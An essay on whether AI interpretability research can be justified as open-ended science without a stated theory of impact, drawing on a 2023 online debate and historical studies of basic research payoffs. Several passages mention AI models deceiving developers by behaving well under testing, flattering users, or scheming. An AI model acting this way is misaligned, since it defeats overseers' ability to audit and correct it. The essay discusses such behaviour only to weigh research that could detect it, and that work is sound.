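# The argument that scientific understanding of neural networks pays off unpredictably

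## Interpretability and the general-science argument for it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by examining the numbers inside it. It is needed because engineers don't write a neural network the way a programmer writes an accounting package, line by line and knowing what each line is for. They choose the network's architecture, which fixes how layers of simple units connect, and then run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs score well on an enormous set of examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, ends up with billions of weights that no person chose. An essay on safety strategy, *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, says modern AI engineering is about building enormous networks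 and training them on enormous amounts of data, and is "not about comprehending minds".

The makers of a neural network can record every intermediate value, run the computation as slowly as they like, and alter any number to see what changes. This is far more control than a neuroscientist gets from a brain scanner. But they lack a way to interpret what they observe, and most of the field's terms refer to attempts to do so.

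A network's activations are the values it computes between input and output. A *feature* is a property that the activations represent. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one unit responds to wheels and another to cars. A *circuit* is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together perform a recognisable computation. For example, the weights from the wheel unit to the car unit are positive only at the bottom of the image, because cars have their wheels at the bottom. Most features don't correspond to a single unit, though. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units and letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to separate the overlapping features. It splits the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and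 people may be able to name what each one represents. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained sparse autoencoders on one of its models and found a component for sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user.

Two other tools are simpler. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to detect some property from the activations. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and a probe could determine the positions of the pieces from its activations. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in the activations. For example, subtracting the activations on a sad prompt from those on a joyful one gives a direction that should make the text more joyful when added as the model writes.

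*Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms and representations inside a network. Ambitious work in this branch aims for a full or near-full understanding. Pragmatic interpretability instead starts from a concrete safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for a goal for future ones.

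Much of the interest in interpretability comes from people who worry about *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. They commonly ask for a project's *theory of impact*, a stated series of steps from the research to the good it should do, so that others can criticize each step. Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once listed twenty such theories for interpretability. One is auditing for deception. Roughly, a model that had learned to deceive its developers would behave well whenever they tested it, but its internal workings would differ from an honest model's. An interpretability tool could detect the difference, and the developers would then hold the model back or change it.

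Safety researchers insist on this more than most scientists do because there are few of them and many expect dangerous AI systems within years. They also know that people who enjoy a problem can easily decide it matters.

### A post and its replies

The best-known version of the argument this report examines comes from an exchange in August 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued against most of Nanda's list. His general complaint was that, for almost any practical aim, people would do better without interpretability.

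One hope for interpretability is that it will help people predict future systems. The standard example was the induction head, a small mechanism in language models that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". Induction heads appear abruptly during training, which suggested that closely studying a network's insides could reveal when new abilities will arrive. Charbel-Raphaël answered that researchers had seen the jump by ordinary means, by measuring the model's error during training and testing whether it could copy random sequences. Interpretability then showed which mechanism appeared at the same moment. He saw the same pattern in the history of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, and asked whether anyone had a counterexample.

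Charbel-Raphaël assessed interpretability as a way to audit models for deception using a scale from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had ranked interpretability tools in eight levels. Only the top two levels offer some means against a deceptive model, and Charbel-Raphaël judged that the field had reached level two. He wrote that if DeepMind announced tomorrow that it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting. He was equally critical of the plan to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones, because a feature that resembles a gun may mean only that the model can recognise guns.

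Charbel-Raphaël also briefly anticipated the pure-science defence of interpretability. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, had ended a note on the field's aims with a passage about beauty and curiosity, in which Charbel-Raphaël found little "beyond a hope for serendipitous discovery". Astronomy had also come up in his conversations with friends who defended the field. He set this line of argument aside as too general and moved on to specifics.

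Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought it was a mistake to focus on interpretability's particular uses. "Big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine before those breakthroughs," he wrote under Charbel-Raphaël's post. He asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what electricity was, or Galileo justifying astronomy by its practical value. Interpretability seemed to him the best available bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which "by itself is sufficient to recommend it". He also thought that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the end state they want ("backchaining") and too little forwards from a subject that gives quick feedback and some traction on real problems, while most machine-learning researchers make the opposite mistake.

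Charbel-Raphaël assessed the named routes to impact one at a time, judged nearly all of them poor, and concluded that the overall case is poor. Ngo objects that this leaves out benefits nobody can predict, which in the history of science have sometimes been far larger than the predicted ones. A critic could therefore refute every entry on Nanda's list without answering Ngo's objection.

Charbel-Raphaël replied that the objection proves too much, since it could be used to recommend any research at all. Ngo answered that he would instead look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena, and above all quick feedback from reality. He wrote that a standard requiring anything more concrete would have excluded almost all the great science of the past. He therefore judges research by its subject and the quality of its feedback, without requiring researchers to know where it will lead.

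Hubinger, whose doubts about catching deception the post had quoted, also responded. He called the post well done but mostly disagreed with it, and was surprised that it left out unknown unknowns, as Ngo had pointed out. He gave two other reasons for supporting interpretability. He expected it to be necessary for good safety evaluations, and he thought the other ways of discouraging deception were even harder. Critics can check both reasons, which are ordinary theories of impact.

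In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël partly conceded to his critics. He wrote that he should have been more charitable to the second-order effects of understanding, that scientific understanding has "genuine value that I was dismissing", and that he had more sympathy for exploratory work whose uses nobody yet knows. This changed how he counted benefits, but his complaint about the evidence remained, because he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the classical alternatives at a practical goal on a realistic model.

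Ngo returned to the theme in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would ground its projects in proxy tasks. He said he was sceptical of choosing work based on theories of change, comparative advantage, or whether it will pay off within ten years, because such reasoning steers people away from important science. He also made a claim he called provocative, that hardly anyone could state a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to predict this before developing the theory, and then also rejecting any plan that would take more than ten years.

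The 2025 statement goes further than the 2023 one. The examples of electricity and Galileo illustrate that uses are hard to foresee. The examples of Newton and Darwin are used to argue that habitually asking about payoff does damage, because people who must justify each step by its payoff will never take the steps that lead to a new theory. Ngo connected this to his complaint that much of his field no longer even aims to solve misalignment and settles for small reductions in risk. One reader answered that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks small improvements can win should favour them. Ngo's comment was about more than interpretability, and he added a note that the DeepMind team was not its main target.

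### Six premises

Ngo's comments run to a few paragraphs and leave several steps unspoken. In full, the argument needs these:

1. Understanding a technology or a part of nature has often brought large benefits that nobody foresaw.
2. A specific theory of impact is therefore the wrong test for research of this kind.
3. Neural networks are the kind of object for which this holds.
4. Interpretability yields that kind of understanding.
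5. The benefits come in time, and still apply to the AI systems that exist by then.
6. The benefits help safety more than they add danger.

If all six premises hold, interpretability deserves people and money even when nobody can say how a given project will make advanced AI safer. Ngo stated premises 1, 2 and 4 in roughly this form. A defender of astronomy in 1610 could have relied on the first four alone, because Galileo had no deadline and studying Jupiter's moons posed no danger. The argument for AI also needs premises 5 and 6, because time may be short and a better understanding of AI could make it more dangerous.

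Premise 1 is a claim about frequency, which the usual examples cannot establish. Galileo, Newton and Darwin were picked after they had succeeded. A fair count would include the subjects that able people pursued for decades to no effect, and there are few anecdotes about those. Ngo's claim is also narrower than the premise, because it concerns only what *big breakthroughs* make possible. Someone deciding whether to fund a field also needs to know how likely a breakthrough is, and the electricity example shows only how much one can be worth.

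Ngo and Charbel-Raphaël disagree about the step from premise 1 to premise 2. If demanding a theory of impact would have ruled out Darwin's work, then the test sometimes rejects valuable research. It may still be the best test available if the alternatives admit a hundred fruitless projects for each one like Darwin's. Someone would also have to check how well Ngo's own criteria (depth, fascination, quick feedback) have picked out valuable research.

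Premise 3 is open to doubt. Physics proved useful because nature turned out to follow compact laws. A trained network might also contain compact regularities, perhaps ones that every efficient mind must share, or it might be millions of small tricks that happen to work together. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* contains a prediction that understanding today's systems will reveal "an incredible mess". Studying a mess can still be useful, as it is in medicine, but it yields many local facts instead of one theory with many uses.

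The worry about premise 4 is that even if networks have laws, interpretability may not be the way to find them. One commenter under the 2023 post argued that people who want a principled theory of deep learning should work on one directly, and named the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training. On this view, interpretability is best for collecting data points, and this works better when a provisional theory shows which ones are anomalies. Ngo disagreed, writing that a grand theory must connect networks to the structure of the real world. He did not expect that sort of mathematics to help much with this, just as classical learning theory had not helped predict the success of deep networks. He pointed to superposition and induction heads as findings more fundamental than a description of one circuit.

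The Othello network was the strongest evidence for Ngo's side. Zach Furman, who works on the theory of deep learning, called the correspondence between structure in the data and structure in the network the most striking thing to come out of interpretability. Theories that treat a network as a generic function-fitter give no reason to expect that one trained only on lists of moves would represent the board. This network did, and interventions on its activations showed that it uses the representation to choose its predictions. Ngo said Furman's comment captured his view. A later analysis made the result somewhat less impressive, finding that the network works out the board with many separate rules of thumb rather than a clean algorithm.

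Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who commented on Charbel-Raphaël's post, thought that mechanistic interpretability must succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. By his standard, researchers should be able to explain any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to capture 90 per cent of the optimisation that went into it, so that a model rebuilt from their explanation would perform as if it had received 90 per cent of the original training compute. He estimated that the full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take 200,000 pages or more. The field was very far from meeting this standard. The well-known work on curve detectors in image models accounted for about half of the relevant loss, which he judged to be probably well under a tenth of the optimisation.

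Greenblatt's standard suits someone who wants to certify that a particular model is not deceptive. It suits the general-science argument less well, since Darwin's theory proved useful without accounting for every organism. But a defender who rejects the standard for this reason has to propose another, or no evidence could count against premise 4.

Premise 5 concerns when results arrive and how long they stay useful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it, including the order in which they build things. If the order matters, knowledge that arrives after dangerous systems do is worth much less than the same knowledge a few years earlier. Ngo's impatience with ten-year horizons is in tension with this, since Newton and Darwin are good examples partly because their work took a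 long time to become useful. The results must also hold when designs change, because an insight that applies only to the current architecture may be obsolete by the time it is needed.

As for premise 6, nobody can steer a benefit towards safety beforehand if nobody can foresee it. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the reasoning needed to untangle the mess into an AI that people can aim also helps to untangle it for other purposes, including greater capability. The successes that the field's defenders cite partly support this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford page written against the sceptics, mentions two that improved performance: a 2013 attribution method that its inventors used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models (an alternative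 design for language models). In 2025 a reader asked Ngo whether open-ended curiosity had driven AI into its present trouble. Ngo answered that the early field had tried to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning put that effort on hold to chase measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

### Strong, moderate and weak forms

People who use the argument often slide between three conclusions, and the premises support them to very different degrees.

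The strong form of the argument is that interpretability needs no theory of impact, as in Ngo's phrase "by itself is sufficient". Someone who accepts it doesn't have to explain what a project is for, so long as the project is good science. The strong form requires premise 2 in full. It also requires premises 5 and 6 to hold by default, without anyone checking them for each project, because a researcher who argues that her results will arrive in time and favour safety has begun to write a theory of impact.

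The moderate form requires only a coarse theory of impact. "People can make a machine safe more reliably when they know how it works" is such a theory, though it names no tool or date. Ngo offered a similarly coarse one in the same comment, when he wrote that understanding what goes on inside the networks is the way to get safety by design. His text therefore supports the moderate form at least as well as the strong one, and much of the later quarrel over whether he rejects theories of impact comes from reading one sentence without the other. It is hard to decide how coarse is too coarse. The sentence about machines would equally justify research on the chips that run the networks. A usable theory has to specify what needs to be understood (how models represent goals, for instance) and why ignorance of that in particular is dangerous. It also has to allow for the conclusion that a given project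 is irrelevant to that understanding.

The weak form of the argument holds that some fraction of researchers should follow curiosity without a fixed destination, because a few very large successes can make up for many failures. In the announcement Ngo objected to, the DeepMind team granted that basic science might have a heavier tail, meaning that more of its value comes from rare large successes, and that ideally some of the field should work that way, though its members disagreed about how much. They still wanted the next researcher to move away from curiosity-driven work, arguing that it attracts more people than its value warrants because researchers enjoy it.

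The two sides of the 2023 debate were closer on how much effort interpretability should get than their tone suggests. Ngo conceded that, given the numbers in the post, people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël called interpretability research commendable, and one of his main practical complaints was that too high a proportion of junior researchers went into it. Neither said what the right share would be.

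The strong, moderate and weak forms of the argument set different requirements for a project. Suppose a student wants to reverse-engineer how a tiny network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Under the strong form, she needs only a good scientific question. Under the moderate form, she should be able to say which general fact about networks the work might expose and why that fact bears on safety. Under the weak form, she competes for a limited share of resources with every other curiosity-driven project, including those outside interpretability.

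### Two claims that sound similar

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on mechanistic interpretability, argued in 2025 that studying existing networks is the best way to build a proper science of intelligence. He thinks most of the research needed to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, requires a basic grasp of that science.

One of his examples is that nobody knows how to express in mathematics an instruction to copy a strawberry without wrecking the world. One reason, he says, is that "strawberry" and "not destroying something" are fuzzy concepts in human heads, and nobody knows what such concepts correspond to in code. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, evidently has some working version of "strawberry", and people who understood how it answers questions about strawberries might be less confused about what a concept is. Goals pose a similar puzzle.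 He does not expect to find a neat goal circuit in today's models, and he suspects that a goal becomes visible only over many steps of a model's operation, so research on goals would come later. The work does not require a complete account of the model, since much of what the weights hold is probably memorised material that stops mattering once its general pattern is clear.

Bushnaq told one reader that good interpretability would make people less confused about what target to give an AI, but that he did not mean it would solve the problem. He used to have no idea how a real-world reasoner could favour simple hypotheses over complicated ones, given how hard it is to compute which is simplest, and he says studying networks has left him less puzzled. He hopes for understanding deep enough to get a complicated thing right on the first critical attempt, as he believed the builders of the LIGO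 gravitational-wave detector had done, though a reader told him they had not.

Bushnaq argues for a specific benefit. He thinks confusion about concepts and goals blocks alignment, and that interpretability removes this confusion. His argument and the general-science argument can fail independently. If engineers could align powerful systems by trial and error, without any science of minds, his argument would fail, while Ngo's would lose only one of its possible benefits. If historians showed that undirected research seldom produces benefits, the general-science argument would lose its first premise, but Bushnaq's would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on how useful research is on average. The two arguments overlap in his aside that understanding is good in general, where he writes that arguments about training methods would get less stuck on philosophy if the people arguing agreed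 on what those methods do to the inside of a model.

The other related argument comes from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He replied to Charbel-Raphaël that he saw his colleagues' interpretability work mainly as a bet on new *affordances*, new things people can do that help them build or improve alignment techniques. He said he could not speak for the company, or even for its interpretability team, whose members held quite different views.

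One of his examples was debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A debater could use interpretability to check what topics its opponent was "thinking about" and criticise its hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. In another example, a tool that finds the cruxes behind a model's output would help people construct situations that make the model fail. It could also help them work out, after an alarming incident, whether the model had schemed, exploited a loophole in its instructions, or simply not known something.

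Shah agreed with Ngo that nobody can say what the tools will look like after years of further work, so he did not try very hard to reason backwards from these examples to the projects of the time. He liked principled understanding of deep learning, but wrote that if that were his goal, he would not be doing basic research on interpretability. He thus directly rejected premise 4, though he sympathized with much of the rest of the argument.

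Shah's bet is also easier to lose. He had become less enthusiastic about projects that reverse-engineer one more small algorithm by hand with established techniques, and he wanted to apply interpretability to practical tasks such as fixing a fault in a model. He did not expect it to beat other methods yet, but he reasoned that people who misunderstand the model will fail at the task and so discover their mistake. The DeepMind team's turn to proxy tasks in 2025 extends this idea. The idea is also the part of Shah's view that conflicts most with Ngo's, because researchers who test their understanding this way learn within weeks which curiosity-driven work to drop.

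## How often basic research has paid off, how late and in which field

Defenders of pure science used Ngo's example of electricity before anyone had trained a neural network. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the American educator Abraham Flexner (1939) recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, whom he considered the most useful worker in science in the world. Eastman named the radio pioneer Marconi. Flexner answered that Marconi's share in the development of radio was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had done the decisive calculations on electricity and magnetism in 1865, Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither man had any interest in the work's practical uses.

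Flexner claimed that most of the great discoveries that ended up benefiting people came from men and women who only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. He accepted that freeing scientists from the demand for usefulness would also free "some harmless cranks" and waste money. He thought the satisfaction of understanding was enough to justify research, without any practical benefit. Still, he argued that the waste in developing bacteriology was negligible compared with the advantages that came from Pasteur, Koch, Ehrlich and their colleagues. That is probably true of bacteriology, but to judge the general policy of funding curiosity, he would also have had to count the waste in sciences that never produced such benefits.

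Six years later, Vannevar Bush (1945), head of the wartime research office, expressed the same belief in *Science the Endless Frontier*, a report to the US President. He argued that new medicines, weapons and industries all depend on new knowledge of nature, and that only basic research supplies it. In two phrases that became famous, he described basic research as "performed without thought of practical ends" and as "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that general knowledge gives people the means to answer many practical problems, though it may not completely answer any one of them.

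The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, pointed out that Bush's phrase about practical ends sounds like a definition, and that many readers have wanted to take it as one. If research counts as basic only when nobody had a use in mind, a test of Bush's claim would leave out fundamental discoveries made by people working on practical problems, such as Pasteur's. Flexner himself described how Pasteur worked on diseased vines and brewers' troubles, solved the immediate problem, and drew far-reaching theory from it.

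The economist Richard Nelson made a different case for basic research in his 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A firm that pays for such research can't tell what products will come of it, and other firms will pick up many of the uses. So the firm stops spending once its own expected return no longer covers the cost, even though one more project would still be worth its cost to society. On this reasoning, company laboratories doing any basic research at all is evidence that the country should do more of it. Decades later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson still held that basic research makes an unpredictable but often large range of inventions easier.

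Nelson's argument implies that companies left to themselves will spend too little on basic research overall, but it doesn't help anyone choose which subjects to fund. Nelson also counts the knowledge that spills over to other firms as a gain. A defender of interpretability can't assume that, because some of this knowledge may make AI more dangerous.

### Why the famous cases prove little

Flexner, like Ngo, picked his cases after they had succeeded, so they don't show how often basic research pays off. Suppose that ten discoveries in a century became famous for uses nobody had foreseen. Flexner could have told the same ten stories whether they came out of a hundred lines of research or ten thousand. A funder backing one of those lines would have had a one-in-ten chance of such a success in the first case and a one-in-a-thousand chance in the second.

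People also simplify success stories when they retell them. Some of Flexner's own examples fit his claim badly. He says that mathematicians developed probability theory to rationalise gambling and failed, but that the theory became the basis of insurance. Although the use was unexpected, the mathematicians had a practical aim. His rayon example is weaker still. The water supply failed one day at the Count de Chardonnet's factory, and the workmen noticed that the fibre spun better dry. This was an accident in production and involved no curiosity-driven research.

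A more careful historian can avoid picking favourites by taking a list of important inventions and tracing the work that went into each. Researchers did this several times from the 1960s on, and their studies are much better evidence than anecdotes. But a study of this kind measures the wrong probability for the purpose. It estimates how much of the work behind successful inventions was basic, whereas the funder needs to know how much basic work ends in a successful invention. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

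$$P(\text{use}\mid\text{basic}) = \frac{P(\text{basic}\mid\text{use})\,P(\text{use})}{P(\text{basic})}$$

Even if most of the work behind successful inventions was basic, basic research may be no more likely to be used than other research. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the work behind successful inventions was basic, that 60 per cent of all research was basic, and that 2 per cent of all research is ever used. Basic research then has a 2 per cent chance of being used, the same as other research. The tracing studies estimate only the first of these three quantities.

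### Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Defense Department set out to learn what it was getting for its research money. Teams of military and civilian specialists studied 20 weapon systems and major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, the C-141 transport aircraft, a navigation satellite and several naval mines. In each one they looked for science and technology that the previous generation of equipment had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that examined or tested it. In a typical event, which lasted six months from October 1957, staff at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University worked out how to determine a satellite's whole orbit from the shifting frequency of its radio signal during a single pass.

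*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 such events. In 61 per cent of them, the people involved were trying to meet a specific requirement of a system. More than 85 per cent of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Chalmers Sherwin, a Pentagon research official, and Colonel Raymond Isenson, the project's director, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed about 9 per cent of the events as science, including 0.3 per cent as undirected science. Many readers concluded that undirected science had contributed almost nothing to modern weapons.

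Isenson did not think the figures could show that. His teams had looked only at work done between the end of the Second World War and 1963, a window of seventeen years. Basic research commissioned to solve an assigned problem reached a weapon system about nine years after its conception, but some undirected basic research took twenty years or more. The study would have missed most research that slow, so Isenson warned readers against drawing conclusions from it about the long-term value of undirected research. He also doubted that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor, however badly they wanted a smaller amplifier.

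The study had other weaknesses, which its director openly acknowledged. Each team had about three months per system. The study examined perhaps a fifth of the events it could have found for the C-141, but over 95 per cent for two of the naval mines. As a check, two teams studied the same torpedo independently. One examined almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's. This suggests the method was fairly consistent. The counting rule is harder to defend because it gave all 710 events the same weight, even though one of them, as an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) observed, was the transistor.

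The National Science Foundation, the US agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them. It charted the events leading to each innovation, going back as far as the 1850s, and sorted them into research without a practical aim, research with one, and development. About 70 per cent of the events were research without a practical aim, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

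Most of the disagreement between 0.3 per cent and 70 per cent seems to come from how far back each group traced inventions, and neither stopping point is the correct one. The further back one traces an invention, the more of the research behind it counts as undirected, almost automatically, until the share approaches 100 per cent. Nobody in 1860 had conceived of a video tape recorder, for example, so no research done then could have had one as its mission.

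The length of the window may not be the only reason, though. The same IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article lists differences in the kind of innovation, in how the researchers classified events, and in who the researchers were, and suggests that some of these may matter more. Joseph Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, is much harsher and accuses the Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis before it could settle the question. I'd be cautious about his claim that the Defense Department's analysis was objective, because both agencies paid for a study and got an answer that suited them. Isenson found that the Defense Department had financed more than 85 per cent of the new knowledge in its weapons, and concluded that the department couldn't rely on the rest of the economy to produce such knowledge.

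One finding from Hindsight supports Ngo's objection to theories of impact, and another weakens it. In support, Isenson's teams found at least four cases in which a researcher's peers did not believe in a new idea that later became a dominant technology. The researcher broke away, found other funding and carried on. Isenson judged that managers who enforced reasonable cost-effectiveness criteria would probably have killed all of these technologies. Ngo makes almost the same complaint, but uses Darwin as an example where Isenson uses missiles.

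The other finding concerns the science used in the most weapons, which covered information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems that design engineers faced. This supports having a coarse theory of impact, in the previous section's sense, much more than having none.

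### Tracing medical advances

In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease back to the papers that had been essential to them, and classified those papers. They reported that 41 per cent were not clinically oriented when written and that 62 per cent were basic research.

If 62 per cent of the essential papers were basic and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical orientation, then at least 21 per cent were both basic and clinically oriented, like Pasteur's work. These papers fit neither Bush's description of basic research as done "without thought of practical ends" nor the idea that useful research is applied research.

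Scientists have cited Comroe and Dripps's paper ever since when they ask for money or defend their methods. More than thirty years later, Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) still defended it against a critic. Richard Smith, in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987), had called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. In response, Grant, Green and Mason, in *From bedside to bench* (2010), tried to repeat the original method on the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had described it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

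Grant and colleagues then carried out a replacement study. They surveyed experts to pick five of the most important advances in newborn care, and used publication databases to identify the research underneath each. Between 2 and 21 per cent of it was basic, with a lag of about 17 years. Some of the large gap between that and the earlier 62 per cent surely comes from the choice of specialty and the definition of "basic". Grant and colleagues warned against making too much of their own numbers, because their method also had serious limitations. They were worried about policy because British research councils had raised basic research from 42 to 61 per cent of their civil spending during the 1990s, and people were arguing for such increases, sometimes implicitly, from a study that did not hold up.

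### Following research forward

Measuring how often research pays off requires starting with the research and following it forward. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They identified all 101 articles in six leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly claimed their technology held promise for treating or preventing disease, then checked what had happened by October 2002.

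| Outcome by October 2002 | Technologies out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Licensed and in extensive use | 1 |

All 101 articles in the study stated a benefit, which AI safety researchers would call a theory of impact. Experts wrote the articles and top journals published them, but only about one in twenty led to a licensed treatment. The study is therefore evidence against the view that a plausible theory of impact makes success likely. It can't show that research without one does better, because it had no comparison group of papers that promised nothing. The team also didn't look for uses the articles had failed to mention, so a discovery that fell short as a drug but later became a standard laboratory tool would have counted as a failure.

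In the same study, a technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to have one. The strongest predictor of progress was industry involvement. Technologies moved into clinical testing about eight times faster when an article had an author who worked in industry, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to nineteen. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have been good at joining projects that would have succeeded anyway.

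Patents allow the same exercise on a much larger scale because they list relevant earlier work, often including scientific papers. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A paper cited by a patent is one step away from it, and anything that paper cites is two steps away. Among papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent were connected to a patent in this way, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps.

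The 80 per cent figure is far higher than the 5 per cent, but it measures a much looser connection. A chain of three citations may include a passing mention in a paper's introduction, and many patents never become products. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that science and invention proceed independently.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat examined 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced a paper that a patent later cited. The study found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely a patent was to cite the work.

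Comparisons like these can mislead if funders give more money to areas that were about to flourish anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues dealt with this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) by using quirks in the NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology firms. About half of the patents that built on NIH research were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

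### Whether, when and where

People who call the payoff of research unpredictable may mean that nobody knows whether a project will prove useful, when it will, or in which field. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence for unpredictability is strongest on which field benefits. Half of the medical patents were in a different disease area from the one NIH had funded, and Isenson reported that over 80 per cent of Hindsight's events had found use in more than one weapon system. Flexner's example of gamblers and insurers is at least consistent with this. But in the NIH and Hindsight studies, the unexpected uses were still close to the original subject. NIH money for one disease helped with another, and missile research helped with other military equipment. Nothing in these studies suggests that research is as likely to help distant subjects as close ones,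 and a funder who cares about heart disease would be unwise to pay for unrelated research. It is therefore reasonable to expect interpretability research to benefit some part of AI that nobody has predicted, but that part may not be safety.

The timing of payoffs is less mysterious than the anecdotes suggest, because the lags are consistently long. They were roughly nine years for directed work, seventeen for newborn care, and twenty or thirty for much of the research behind the TRACES innovations, though these figures have different starting points. They also come only from research that succeeded, so they don't show that a project with no results after fifteen years is two years from a payoff. Most projects with that record never produce one. Most of the medical promises that showed no progress for a decade showed none later. Mechanistic interpretability is younger than nearly all of these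 lags, so its short list of uses so far is weak evidence against it, but AI may advance too quickly for research that takes this long to help.

It is very hard to predict whether a given project will prove useful, and few do under any strict definition of usefulness. Defenders of curiosity-driven research fairly object that all of these studies count successes rather than measure their value. The transistor counts as one event and a drug that saves millions of lives as one licence, so if most of the value of research comes from a few huge successes, the counts badly understate it. That may well be right, but none of the studies measures it, and a researcher who makes this argument has to accept that her own project probably won't be one of those successes.

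Low odds for each project matter little to a research system that funds many. The five licences out of 101 give a rough success rate of 5 per cent, though with so few successes the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, if projects succeed or fail independently, a funder needs 14 of them for an even chance of at least one licence, and with 100 the chance of getting none is below 1 per cent. This is why Bush could promise a President that science would bring practical benefits without saying which fields they would come from.

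A single line of research is different because its projects share assumptions. In a hypothetical field, there is a 25 per cent chance that the central idea is sound, in which case each project has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the idea is wrong, every project fails. A hundred projects still yield five successes on average, but there is now a 75 per cent chance that none succeeds, and hiring another hundred researchers barely changes that chance.

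Interpretability is somewhere between these two cases. Its several approaches, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, could fail separately, but they all depend on networks containing something that people can understand and use. If networks don't, having many projects is no protection. The history of basic research is therefore a good argument for a society to fund many sciences, including interpretability. An argument for giving interpretability more than an ordinary share needs facts about neural networks and about the field's own record, which Ngo's appeal to Galileo can't provide.

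## Whether research can be justified without a theory of impact

Unforeseen benefits are not enough to justify research without a theory of impact, because research with a specific aim produces them too. Pasteur developed a far more general theory while working on practical problems of fermentation and spoilage in wine and beer, and grants from the National Institutes of Health for one disease often led to patents for another. Defenders of the general-science argument are right that nobody foresaw many of the largest benefits of past research. But to conclude that researchers need no specific theory of impact, they also have to show that requiring one loses more in missed breakthroughs than it saves by avoiding dead ends.

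### "This proves too much"

Charbel-Raphaël replied to Ngo that the argument applies equally to any field. One could equally say that big breakthroughs in the study of beetles open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand, so nobody should ask entomologists for a theory of impact. The same goes for knot theory, medieval history and chip design. If the argument is sound, it supports all of these fields equally, so it doesn't help a funder who can pay only one of two applicants choose between them.

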